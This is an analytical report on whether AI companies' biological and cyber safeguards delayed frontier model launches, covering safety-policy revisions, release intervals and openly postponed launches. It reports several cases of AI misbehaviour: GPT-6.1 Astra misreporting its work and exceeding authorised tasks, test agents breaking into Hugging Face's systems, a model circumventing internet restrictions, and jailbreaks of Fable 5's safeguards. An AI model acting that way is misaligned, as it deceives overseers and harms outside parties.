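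Anthropic's earlier conduct is mixed evidence. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it admitted to several small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic relaxed a rule after failing to meet it, but it also disclosed the failure. The policy's version history records no similar lapse for May 2025. This is mild evidence that Anthropic believed it was complying, since it had promised to publish information about possible breaches from time to time.

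Even under the old wording, a security gap wouldn't automatically have postponed Opus 4. The policy allowed interim measures that provided equal assurance, and Anthropic's example was storing the weights in an isolated, single-purpose network. Serving a popular product from such a network might have been awkward, so a gap could still have meant a limited release or a delay.

It seems most likely that Anthropic found during its final preparations that the security it had built didn't match the policy's wording, and decided to change the wording. That would make the requirement easier to meet, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would otherwise have missed the 22 May launch date. Nobody outside the company knows how long it would have taken to protect the weights from the excluded employees.

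### The promise to define ASL-4

In the introduction to its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Later in the document, it promised more specifically to define the tests for ASL-4 before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic wanted to have rules ready for the next model before that model existed.

Anthropic had done part of this by the time it released Opus 4. Version 2.1 introduced the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerns help for state weapons programmes. A model reaches it if a team with the skills of entry-level biology PhDs could use the model to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected the threshold to require ASL-4 protections, but left their details to "a future update". It also hadn't published the warning-sign tests.

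In its reply to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic cited its October 2024 revision. It made its clearest statement in the changelog for 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before Claude Opus 4's launch, where it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so defining each level's tests in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

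Anthropic therefore disclosed the change before it released Opus 4, which weakens the charge that it secretly broke a promise. The post's author corrected his article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in a document linked from its version history. But he still objected that the main list of changes didn't mention it, and a promise is much less useful if people have to compare documents to learn that it was removed.

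Anthropic's explanation is a better reason for dropping the levels than for dropping the tests. A company's models could be close to one dangerous ability and far from another, so a single level for both may well be unhelpful. But Anthropic had already defined CBRN-4 separately, and could have published warning signs for it without grouping them with anything else. The revised policy required Anthropic to specify the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, whereas the 2023 policy would have required this one level earlier.

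A reader of the post suggested another defence, that Anthropic may not have "reached" ASL-3 in the sense of the original promise because it had never determined that Opus 4 needed that level. This is a fair point about the wording, but it would mean that a precautionary designation did not trigger an obligation that a confirmed one would have, even though Anthropic's policy was to treat the two cases alike.

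Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4 and concluded that it didn't, so it must have had a working definition of ASL-4 internally. Publishing a definition might have taken little time. The old promise could have caused a longer delay if Anthropic had first needed to agree on the tests. Because the promise applied to training, the delay might have come before the model was finished.

Anthropic's other defence was that its board must approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. According to the post, the trust had problems of its own. It was due, according to TIME, to have appointed three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. Anthropic hadn't answered a question about this when the post appeared.

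### What "robust to persistent attempts" came to mean

Anthropic can also ease a requirement without changing its text, by interpreting it less strictly. It did this with the ASL-3 requirement to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, which it interpreted as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon.

Anthropic acknowledged that stricter readings were also reasonable. One would require perfect protection on those routes, and another would require protection against every path to harm, however unlikely. It rejected both partly because the policy as a whole calls for risk management that is "proportional" and "iterative", and because the drawbacks of extreme restrictions could outweigh their benefits and take effort away from other safety work. It also considered a numerical target unworkable, since there are no solid real-world statistics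 on AI-assisted weapons.

The chosen reading leaves some attackers outside the main analysis, such as someone who gets a good plan from Claude in one short session and spends the following months carrying it out alone. Anthropic wasn't confident about how likely this was. It provisionally set such attackers aside because it thought an amateur would benefit far more from repeated advice, though it expected its safeguards to help in these cases too. It also admitted that its protection was weaker against kinds of weapons it hadn't focused on.

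To support its reading, Anthropic said that when it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that it understood its task as ending that. The 2023 policy was stricter than this account implies. In it, Anthropic committed not to deploy an ASL-3 model until "thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe", and predicted that its commitments would be "difficult, binding constraints". By 2025, the requirement was that realistic attackers should be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help.

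Some relaxation was probably unavoidable, because no team of testers can establish that a model poses "no risk". A literal reading of the 2023 sentence might have blocked every model that needed ASL-3. Putting obstacles on the most likely paths is a sensible aim for a company that also monitors its product and fixes problems quickly.

The weakness is that Anthropic interpreted its own policy. When the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, who also decide whether a model may launch. Anthropic published its interpretation in the same month it launched Opus 4, in a report that concluded that the safeguards met the policy as interpreted. A stricter interpretation could have delayed the launch, and outsiders had no chance to argue for one beforehand.

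### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3 and three months before ChatGPT agent. Under the original framework, a beta version from December 2023, OpenAI scored models as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the model's score after safeguards was medium or below.

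The revised framework has only the High and Critical levels, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a High model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both versions allowed OpenAI to release a highly capable model once its safeguards were good enough, but the revised wording gives outsiders less basis for challenging that decision. The original required OpenAI to rate the model on the same scale with and without safeguards, so outsiders could ask why the protected version had scored medium.

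OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. The policy that governed Opus 4 had a similar clause, under which Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Neither company is known to have used its clause for the 2025 launches.

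There is little sign that OpenAI revised the framework to get ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 out on time. The core of the biological threshold, which concerns help for people with only basic training, stayed much the same. OpenAI also later applied the High designation to both products, when it could have claimed that the evidence was insufficient. The revision may have mattered more for o3, since it took effect just as OpenAI was deciding to leave that model below High. OpenAI hasn't said whether it would have classified o3 differently under the old framework.

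### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026, nine months after launching Opus 4, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it called "a comprehensive rewrite", and dropped the general pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate.

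GovAI explained that Anthropic had turned some of its promises into recommendations for the whole industry. One of them asks developers whose models reach certain thresholds to make a strong case that they aren't adding much to the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic intends to promote these recommendations but hasn't committed to following them on its own. A separate appendix covers the commitments that depend on what Anthropic's competitors do.

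Anthropic's reasons for revising its safety policy concern the limits of what one company can achieve. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, an article in a trade newsletter, the original strategy assumed that governments would come to recognise the dangers and help with the most demanding safeguards, such as defences against state hackers. Anthropic concluded that some parts of the strategy had worked as intended, and revised the policy after reassessing its assumptions.

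This argument is serious when applied to safeguards that no company could build alone, but weaker when applied to biological safeguards, which Anthropic had already built without taking its product off sale. A critic could also reply that a promise to pause is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead, which is also when it is hardest to keep.

After readers of version 3.0 asked for clarification, Anthropic added a statement in April 2026 that it "remain[s] free" to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Any company has that freedom, so the statement doesn't replace the promise. Later that month, Anthropic partly addressed the complaint that it judges its own conduct. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

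Anthropic kept more of its biological commitments than of its general ones. GovAI notes that it still promises at least ASL-3 protections, including classifiers and security controls, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A model like Opus 4, which Anthropic had neither cleared nor shown to be dangerous, would get those protections only if the company continued to treat an unresolved result as if the model had reached the threshold. Its 2026 decision to apply them to Haiku 5.5 based on automated tests alone suggests that it still does, at least for biology.

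## Release intervals from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both released top models more often after the summer of 2025, when heightened biological safeguards became routine. The median gap between releases fell from 124 days to 69 at Anthropic and from 108 to 76 at OpenAI. This makes it unlikely that the safeguards caused a large overall slowdown, but releases might have been even faster without them.

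### Which releases count

The intervals depend on which releases count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A release counts here if ordinary customers could use it and it scored at least half a point higher on the index than the company's previous best. Minor versions such as Opus 4.1 count separately. Coding models don't count, nor do "pro" settings, which use more computation on an existing model.

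Half a point is well within Epoch's margins of error, so the rule only excludes near-identical updates. Epoch's scores stop in mid-August 2026. After that, a release counts if the company presented it as its most capable general model.

**Anthropic**

| Model | Release | Days since the last | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | – | ASL-2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 112 | ASL-2 |
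| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | 124 | ASL-2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 | ASL-3 (assumed) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | ASL-3 (assumed) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | ASL-3 (assumed) |
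| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | ASL-3 (assumed) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | Broader: most biology questions diverted at first |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 | Broader: dual-use research restricted |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 | Broader: fuller access for vetted users only |

**OpenAI**

| Model | Release | Days since the last | Biological safeguards |
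|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, updated | 9 April 2024 | – | Below High |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 34 | Below High |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 | Below High |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 | Below High |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 | Below High, with early safeguards added by June |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | High |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 | High (assumed) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 | High (assumed) |
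| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | High (assumed) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | High (assumed) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | High (assumed) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | High |

The latest entries come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 is at the High biological-risk level.

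Models marked "assumed" were released between two models with known safeguards. They probably had safeguards too, since neither company is likely to have dropped the protections and then restored them. This assumption has some support for OpenAI, which in May 2026 described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first of its fast "Instant" models to be treated as High. That implies its slower models already were.

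Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, but Anthropic released it in March. Using the later date would shorten the first interval by a few days and leave the median unchanged. The list covers only general releases, so it omits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but didn't offer to ordinary customers.

### The medians

The interval that ends with a company's first designated top model belongs in neither group, because new safeguards were most likely to cause a delay during that interval. OpenAI's first designation was for ChatGPT agent, which Epoch doesn't score, so OpenAI's interval runs from o3 to GPT-5.

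| | Intervals before, in order of length | Median | Interval ending in the designated model | Intervals after, in order of length | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 112, 124, 125 | 124 | 87 | 12, 42, 55, 56, 69, 70, 73, 75, 84 | 69 |
| OpenAI | 34, 96, 120, 122 | (96 + 120) ÷ 2 = 108 | 113 | 49, 56, 75, 77, 84, 126 | (75 + 77) ÷ 2 = 76 |

Anthropic's release intervals clearly became shorter, since every earlier interval is longer than every later one. OpenAI's change is less clear, because its shortest interval, 34 days, came before the designation, and its longest, 126 days, came right after GPT-5.

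Some of the excluded models were borderline. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but it is excluded because it scored slightly below GPT-5. Including it would make OpenAI's later median 75 days, almost the same as before. Claude Opus 5 scored just below Fable 5, though *Claude Debuts Another Opus* described it as better at many tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rated Opus 5.5 level with Fable 5.1 on most work. Counting both Opus models would lower Anthropic's later median to 48 days, so excluding them understates how much faster Anthropic's releases became.

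### Counting every model

A second rule counts every date up to mid-August 2026 on which Epoch lists a new model from the company, whatever its size. It includes "pro" settings and coding models but leaves out OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| | Median before | Interval ending in the designated model | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 114.5 days (4 intervals) | 87 days | 40 days (11 intervals) |
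| OpenAI | 41 days (12 intervals) | 58 days | 37 days (9 intervals) |

Anthropic again released models much more often. OpenAI's pace hardly changed, which suggests that its faster pace under the first rule partly reflects which of its many models ranked highest. The 58-day gap between o3-pro and GPT-5 was longer than usual for OpenAI, but three of its twelve earlier gaps were longer still. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent during that gap.

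Neither counting rule shows releases slowing down. This doesn't rule out a burden from the heightened safeguards, because some of the models in the wider count didn't have them. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, kept Anthropic's baseline protections.

### Google's different pattern

Google's release intervals lengthened during this period. Under the top-model rule, the gaps between its models before May 2025 were 133, 78, 41 and 69 days, with a median of 73.5. From June 2025 to August 2026, they were 166, 93 and 175 days, with a median of 166. A further gap of 66 days spans the launch of Opus 4.

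This comparison splits Google's releases at the date of Anthropic's first designation, not at the start of any heightened safeguards at Google, so it can't test how biological safeguards affected Google's schedule. It does show that no industry-wide factor was shortening every company's intervals.

Three later intervals are also very few, and their median can change a lot if a company groups its launches differently. Google, for example, sometimes releases models in clusters. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three Gemini 4 models released within nine days that November.

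### What else could have shortened the gaps

The most important alternative explanation for the shorter gaps is that the steps between versions became smaller. Before its first designation, Anthropic gained an average of 5.1 ECI points with each new top model. From Opus 4 to Fable 5, it gained an average of 2.8. OpenAI's average fell from 4.9 points to 2.8 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies were releasing smaller improvements more often, so the shorter gaps don't show that an improvement of the same size took less time.

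Dividing the gains by time partly corrects for this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 15.5 points a year before the designation and 18.5 afterwards. OpenAI's rose by about 19 points a year from April 2024 to April 2025, but by 12 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's figure comes closest in this series to showing a slowdown, but it is weak evidence that safeguards had an effect. The earlier period includes OpenAI's move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the first two, o1-preview and o1, each added about 7 points. The later figure also depends on which models are counted. If GPT-5.5 Pro is included, OpenAI gained about 16.5 points a year between August 2025 and April 2026.

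Epoch AI dates a sharp acceleration in the best score across all companies to April 2024, more than a year before Opus 4. Its later analysis fits a straight line, rising by 14 points a year, to the best scores from September 2024 to June 2026. The designations came in the middle of that period, and the best score kept rising at the same rate afterward, though a delay of a few weeks at one company would be too small to show in the trend.

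Competition may also have brought launches forward. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026, and GPT-6.2 followed Fable 5.2 by eight days. A company that fears losing customers to a rival's new model has a reason to release a modest improvement now instead of a larger one later. That pressure could shorten the intervals between releases even if safeguards added work to each launch.

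More computing power would let a company train and test several models at once. This is hard to adjust for because there are few estimates of the computation used to train these models. Epoch AI gives about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, but no figure for Opus 4 or the later Claude models in its list.

AI systems also took over more of the development work. Anthropic said in November 2026 that AI was writing more than 90% of its code under engineers' supervision, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reported that METR estimated, with many uncertainties, that internal models had roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's AI progress.

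A hypothetical calculation shows how faster development could mask a delay. If AI assistance alone had halved Anthropic's earlier median interval of 124 days, the new median would have been 62 days, but it was 69. Safeguard work could then have added a week to every cycle even though the median fell by 44%. The assumed doubling of speed could just as easily be wrong, or have come too late to affect most of these releases, in which case it would not have masked any delay.

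Gaps can also grow for reasons unrelated to biology. Epoch dates o3's announcement to 20 December 2024, 117 days before its release, and OpenAI never designated that model High. Anthropic's next gap may also be longer, because the company has moved early training of its next model from November to January, according to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*.

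### Why a cost paid once would barely show

An interval is the difference between two dates, so it registers a change in delay from one launch to the next. If both launches are equally late, the delay cancels out:

*actual gap = planned gap + delay to this model − delay to the previous model*

A hypothetical company plans to release a model every 80 days. Building its first classifiers delays one model by 30 days. The company then reuses the classifiers, and adapting and testing them takes 5 days for each later model.

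| | First designated model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 30 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Gap since the previous model | 110 days | 55 days | 80 days | 80 days |

Every designated model in this example is late, but the median gap afterwards is still the planned 80 days. The second model seems early because the one before it was delayed. Safeguards would lengthen the later gaps only if they became more demanding each time, or if the work used people and computers that the company needed for the next model.

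Both companies reused their safeguards, including on models released after GPT-5. OpenAI described the protections on GPT-5.5 Instant as similar to those on earlier models in the series, and Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the safeguards it had already developed for its most capable models. The companies could also improve safeguards that were already in use. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1.

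A long delay to a single model may also not show up in the median. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, the shortest gap in Anthropic's series. Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with broad biology blocks instead of waiting for better classifiers.

If Anthropic had released Fable 5 60 days later and Fable 5.1 had kept its date, the gap before Fable 5 would have been 72 days and the gap after it 24. The median gap would still have been 69 days, so it couldn't have shown whether Anthropic delayed the release by two months or released a narrower product, as it chose to do.

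The gap before each company's first designated model is therefore the most useful one. Opus 4 followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 87 days, a shorter gap than any of Anthropic's previous three. If safeguards delayed it by 30 days, the gap would otherwise have been 57 days. That would have been very short for Anthropic in early 2025, though later that year the company had gaps of 55 and 56 days. GPT-5's gap of 113 days was close to OpenAI's earlier median of 108. If it included a two-week delay, the gap would otherwise have been 99 days, which would have looked just as ordinary.

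A delay of three months is much harder to fit in, because Opus 4's training data ran into March.

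## Launches that were openly postponed or restricted

The time between releases is too coarse a measure to reveal a delay of a few weeks, but companies sometimes announce such delays. OpenAI postponed a model for safety reasons in July 2025, five days before it released ChatGPT agent. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both openly held back or restricted some of their strongest models. These cases help in judging how much weight to give the fact that neither company announced a safety delay for the three designated launches.

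### The open-weight model of summer 2025

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that within the year OpenAI would publish a reasoning model that anyone could download, its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019.

Altman then postponed the open-weight model twice. In June he cited "an unexpected and remarkable technical breakthrough", according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. On 12 July he wrote that OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as Phillips reported in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week, and Altman gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted his colleague Aidan Clark, who explained the high standard by saying that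 this model "can't be deprecated".

OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August, so the second postponement lasted roughly two and a half to three weeks. OpenAI didn't specify the high-risk areas, but the tests it published covered biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it had designated High, in the week it had originally planned to release gpt-oss. It was holding back gpt-oss at the time, though it never designated that model High.

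### Why the test result mattered more for open weights

If someone finds a way to misuse ChatGPT agent, OpenAI can adjust the monitor, ban the account or withdraw the product. It can't do any of this to a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, which an attacker can run without a classifier and retrain to stop refusing, as people have done with many other open models.

OpenAI therefore had to judge before release what gpt-oss could do if an attacker modified it. If OpenAI underestimated GPT-5's biological abilities, its monitors would still block many dangerous answers while it corrected the mistake. It could not correct the same mistake with gpt-oss after releasing the weights. Few safeguards survive once the weights are public, so a High finding would probably have prevented the release under OpenAI's framework.

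OpenAI tried one protection for gpt-oss that would stay with the weights. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. The halving seems to have had little effect, because gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the halving.

### The fine-tuning tests and the release decision

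In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be dangerous so they could estimate the worst case. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

The OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For some of the training material, o3 inserted errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.

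The retraining raised scores substantially where refusals had been hiding the model's knowledge. On a set of long questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding faults in protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to address that weakness.

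In OpenAI's own biology tests, retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. On SecureBio's four tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open model R1 with browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached High capability even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss without a High designation.

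OpenAI's decision not to designate gpt-oss is difficult to reconcile with its announcement two days later that it was designating GPT-5 as a precaution. SecureBio ran the same four tests on GPT-5's thinking model, which also roughly matched o3, and gpt-oss was the model OpenAI could not withdraw after release. Designating GPT-5 required relatively little extra work because monitors were already running on ChatGPT agent, whereas designating gpt-oss might have prevented its release.

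OpenAI had a reasonable defence for publishing gpt-oss. The retrained model was weaker than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI justified GPT-5's designation partly by the updates it expected to make. Other open models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most evaluations, so publishing it added little to what an attacker could already download. Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained those other models, so the comparison probably understated the models' worst-case abilities and overstated what gpt-oss added.

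However, the researchers acknowledged that more data, better tools or further training on the omitted biology might produce a more dangerous version of gpt-oss. They also warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High capability even if no single release made a clear jump. OpenAI had used a similar argument to designate ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier.

The postponement is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to announce a safety delay in July 2025, even if it put the company at some disadvantage against Chinese open-model developers, but weaker evidence that the tests could have stopped the release. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which tests it ran during the extra weeks, or whether their results changed the model.

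### One model, released as Mythos and Fable

When Anthropic previewed its Mythos models in April 2026, it made broader access conditional on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity.

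In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had spent the past few months improving the safeguards and that they were "now robust enough for a general release". This is close to an admission that unfinished safeguards had delayed public access. The length of the delay is uncertain, because Anthropic may also have been improving the model between April and June.

In the month before launch, Anthropic also moved staff from several teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders could not have inferred this reassignment from the launch date.

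Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. Biologists were affected much more, because the classifiers at first diverted almost all of their questions to Opus 4.8.

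Anthropic's biological findings for Fable 5 were stronger than those for Opus 4. The company reported that the model could significantly help a malicious actor, outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others.

In 2025, Anthropic was mainly concerned about people with basic scientific training. In 2026, it also cited sophisticated actors who could disguise weapons work as ordinary research, and state weapons programmes that a capable model might accelerate. A classifier that guards against malicious experts has to restrict questions that legitimate experts also ask, which helps to explain why the scope changed so much more for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.

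Capacity as well as safety limited access to Fable 5. Anthropic planned to charge subscribers usage credits from 23 June until it had enough capacity to include the model in ordinary subscriptions. It gradually relaxed some of the safety limits. Fable 5.1, released in September, could look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them, and Anthropic said its new cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that less restricted model is still available only to vetted organisations because its cyber and biology abilities could be used for good or harm.

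### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time without specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

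The cause was a cybersecurity report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code.

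Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of about 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

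This was the most severe restriction on any of these products, since every user lost access. But a government ordered it after the launch, so it is poor evidence of what a company's own designation would do. The reported cause was unrelated to biology.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing safeguards

GPT-6 Astra is a closer example of what a company does when a model may have crossed a threshold before its safeguards are ready. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, the level above High. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out this level.

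As with the 2025 biological designations, OpenAI acted on Astra before it had proof, but this time the precaution interrupted work. The company paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet its stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

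A separate incident makes the cause of the slowdown harder to isolate. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and attributes the wider slowdown to both the incident and Astra's abilities. It also acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it checked.

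On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened protections against misuse and against the model acting without permission. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI still declined to give a release date. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

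OpenAI also openly restricted access. It initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the first stage of the general release was limited to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities.

OpenAI never published the date it originally planned for Astra's launch, so outsiders know that Astra was late but not by how much. They can't see the delay in the release intervals either, because the gap before Astra was shorter than OpenAI's recent median.

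### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively in testing than the previous version. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without asking.

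Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But OpenAI said it had to balance persistence against the risk that the model would keep working when it should stop and ask. Jain also said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original report didn't identify those evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

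The risk here concerned alignment, meaning whether the model follows its users' intentions and limits. No public account attributes the decision to biological risk. This case also differs from the training incident of 20 September, in which another OpenAI model got around restrictions on internet access.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for an update, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have arrived. The new model was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and InfoCity reported that it was also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for speeding up AI development. OpenAI still offered it to ordinary paying subscribers.

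### Comparing the launches

| Launch | Effect | Risk behind the change | Public evidence on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Added safeguards; narrower use for some virologists | Biology | No safety delay announced; launched at a conference scheduled weeks earlier |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Added safeguards; no detailed help with high-risk biology | Biology | No safety delay announced; no planned date known |
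| GPT-5, August 2025 | Added safeguards; possible access limits for some developers | Biology | April postponement for other stated reasons |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Delay | Unspecified "high-risk areas"; published tests covered biology and cyber | Second postponement of roughly two and a half to three weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Access restriction | Cyber and biology | Limited to trusted partners at launch |
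| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Delay to general access; scope change | Cyber and biology | Anthropic had made wider release depend on safeguards |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | All users lost access | Cyber | About 19 days, by government order |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Delay; access restriction for advanced cyber work | Cyber and unauthorised actions by the model | Delay admitted, length unpublished |
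| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Release cancelled | Alignment | Successor arrived on 17 November |

Concerns about cybersecurity and alignment caused most of the openly acknowledged delays and restrictions. Fable 5 is the clearest case in which concerns about biological risk changed a general release. These concerns may also have contributed to the gpt-oss delay, but OpenAI didn't say so directly.

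### How much the silence proves

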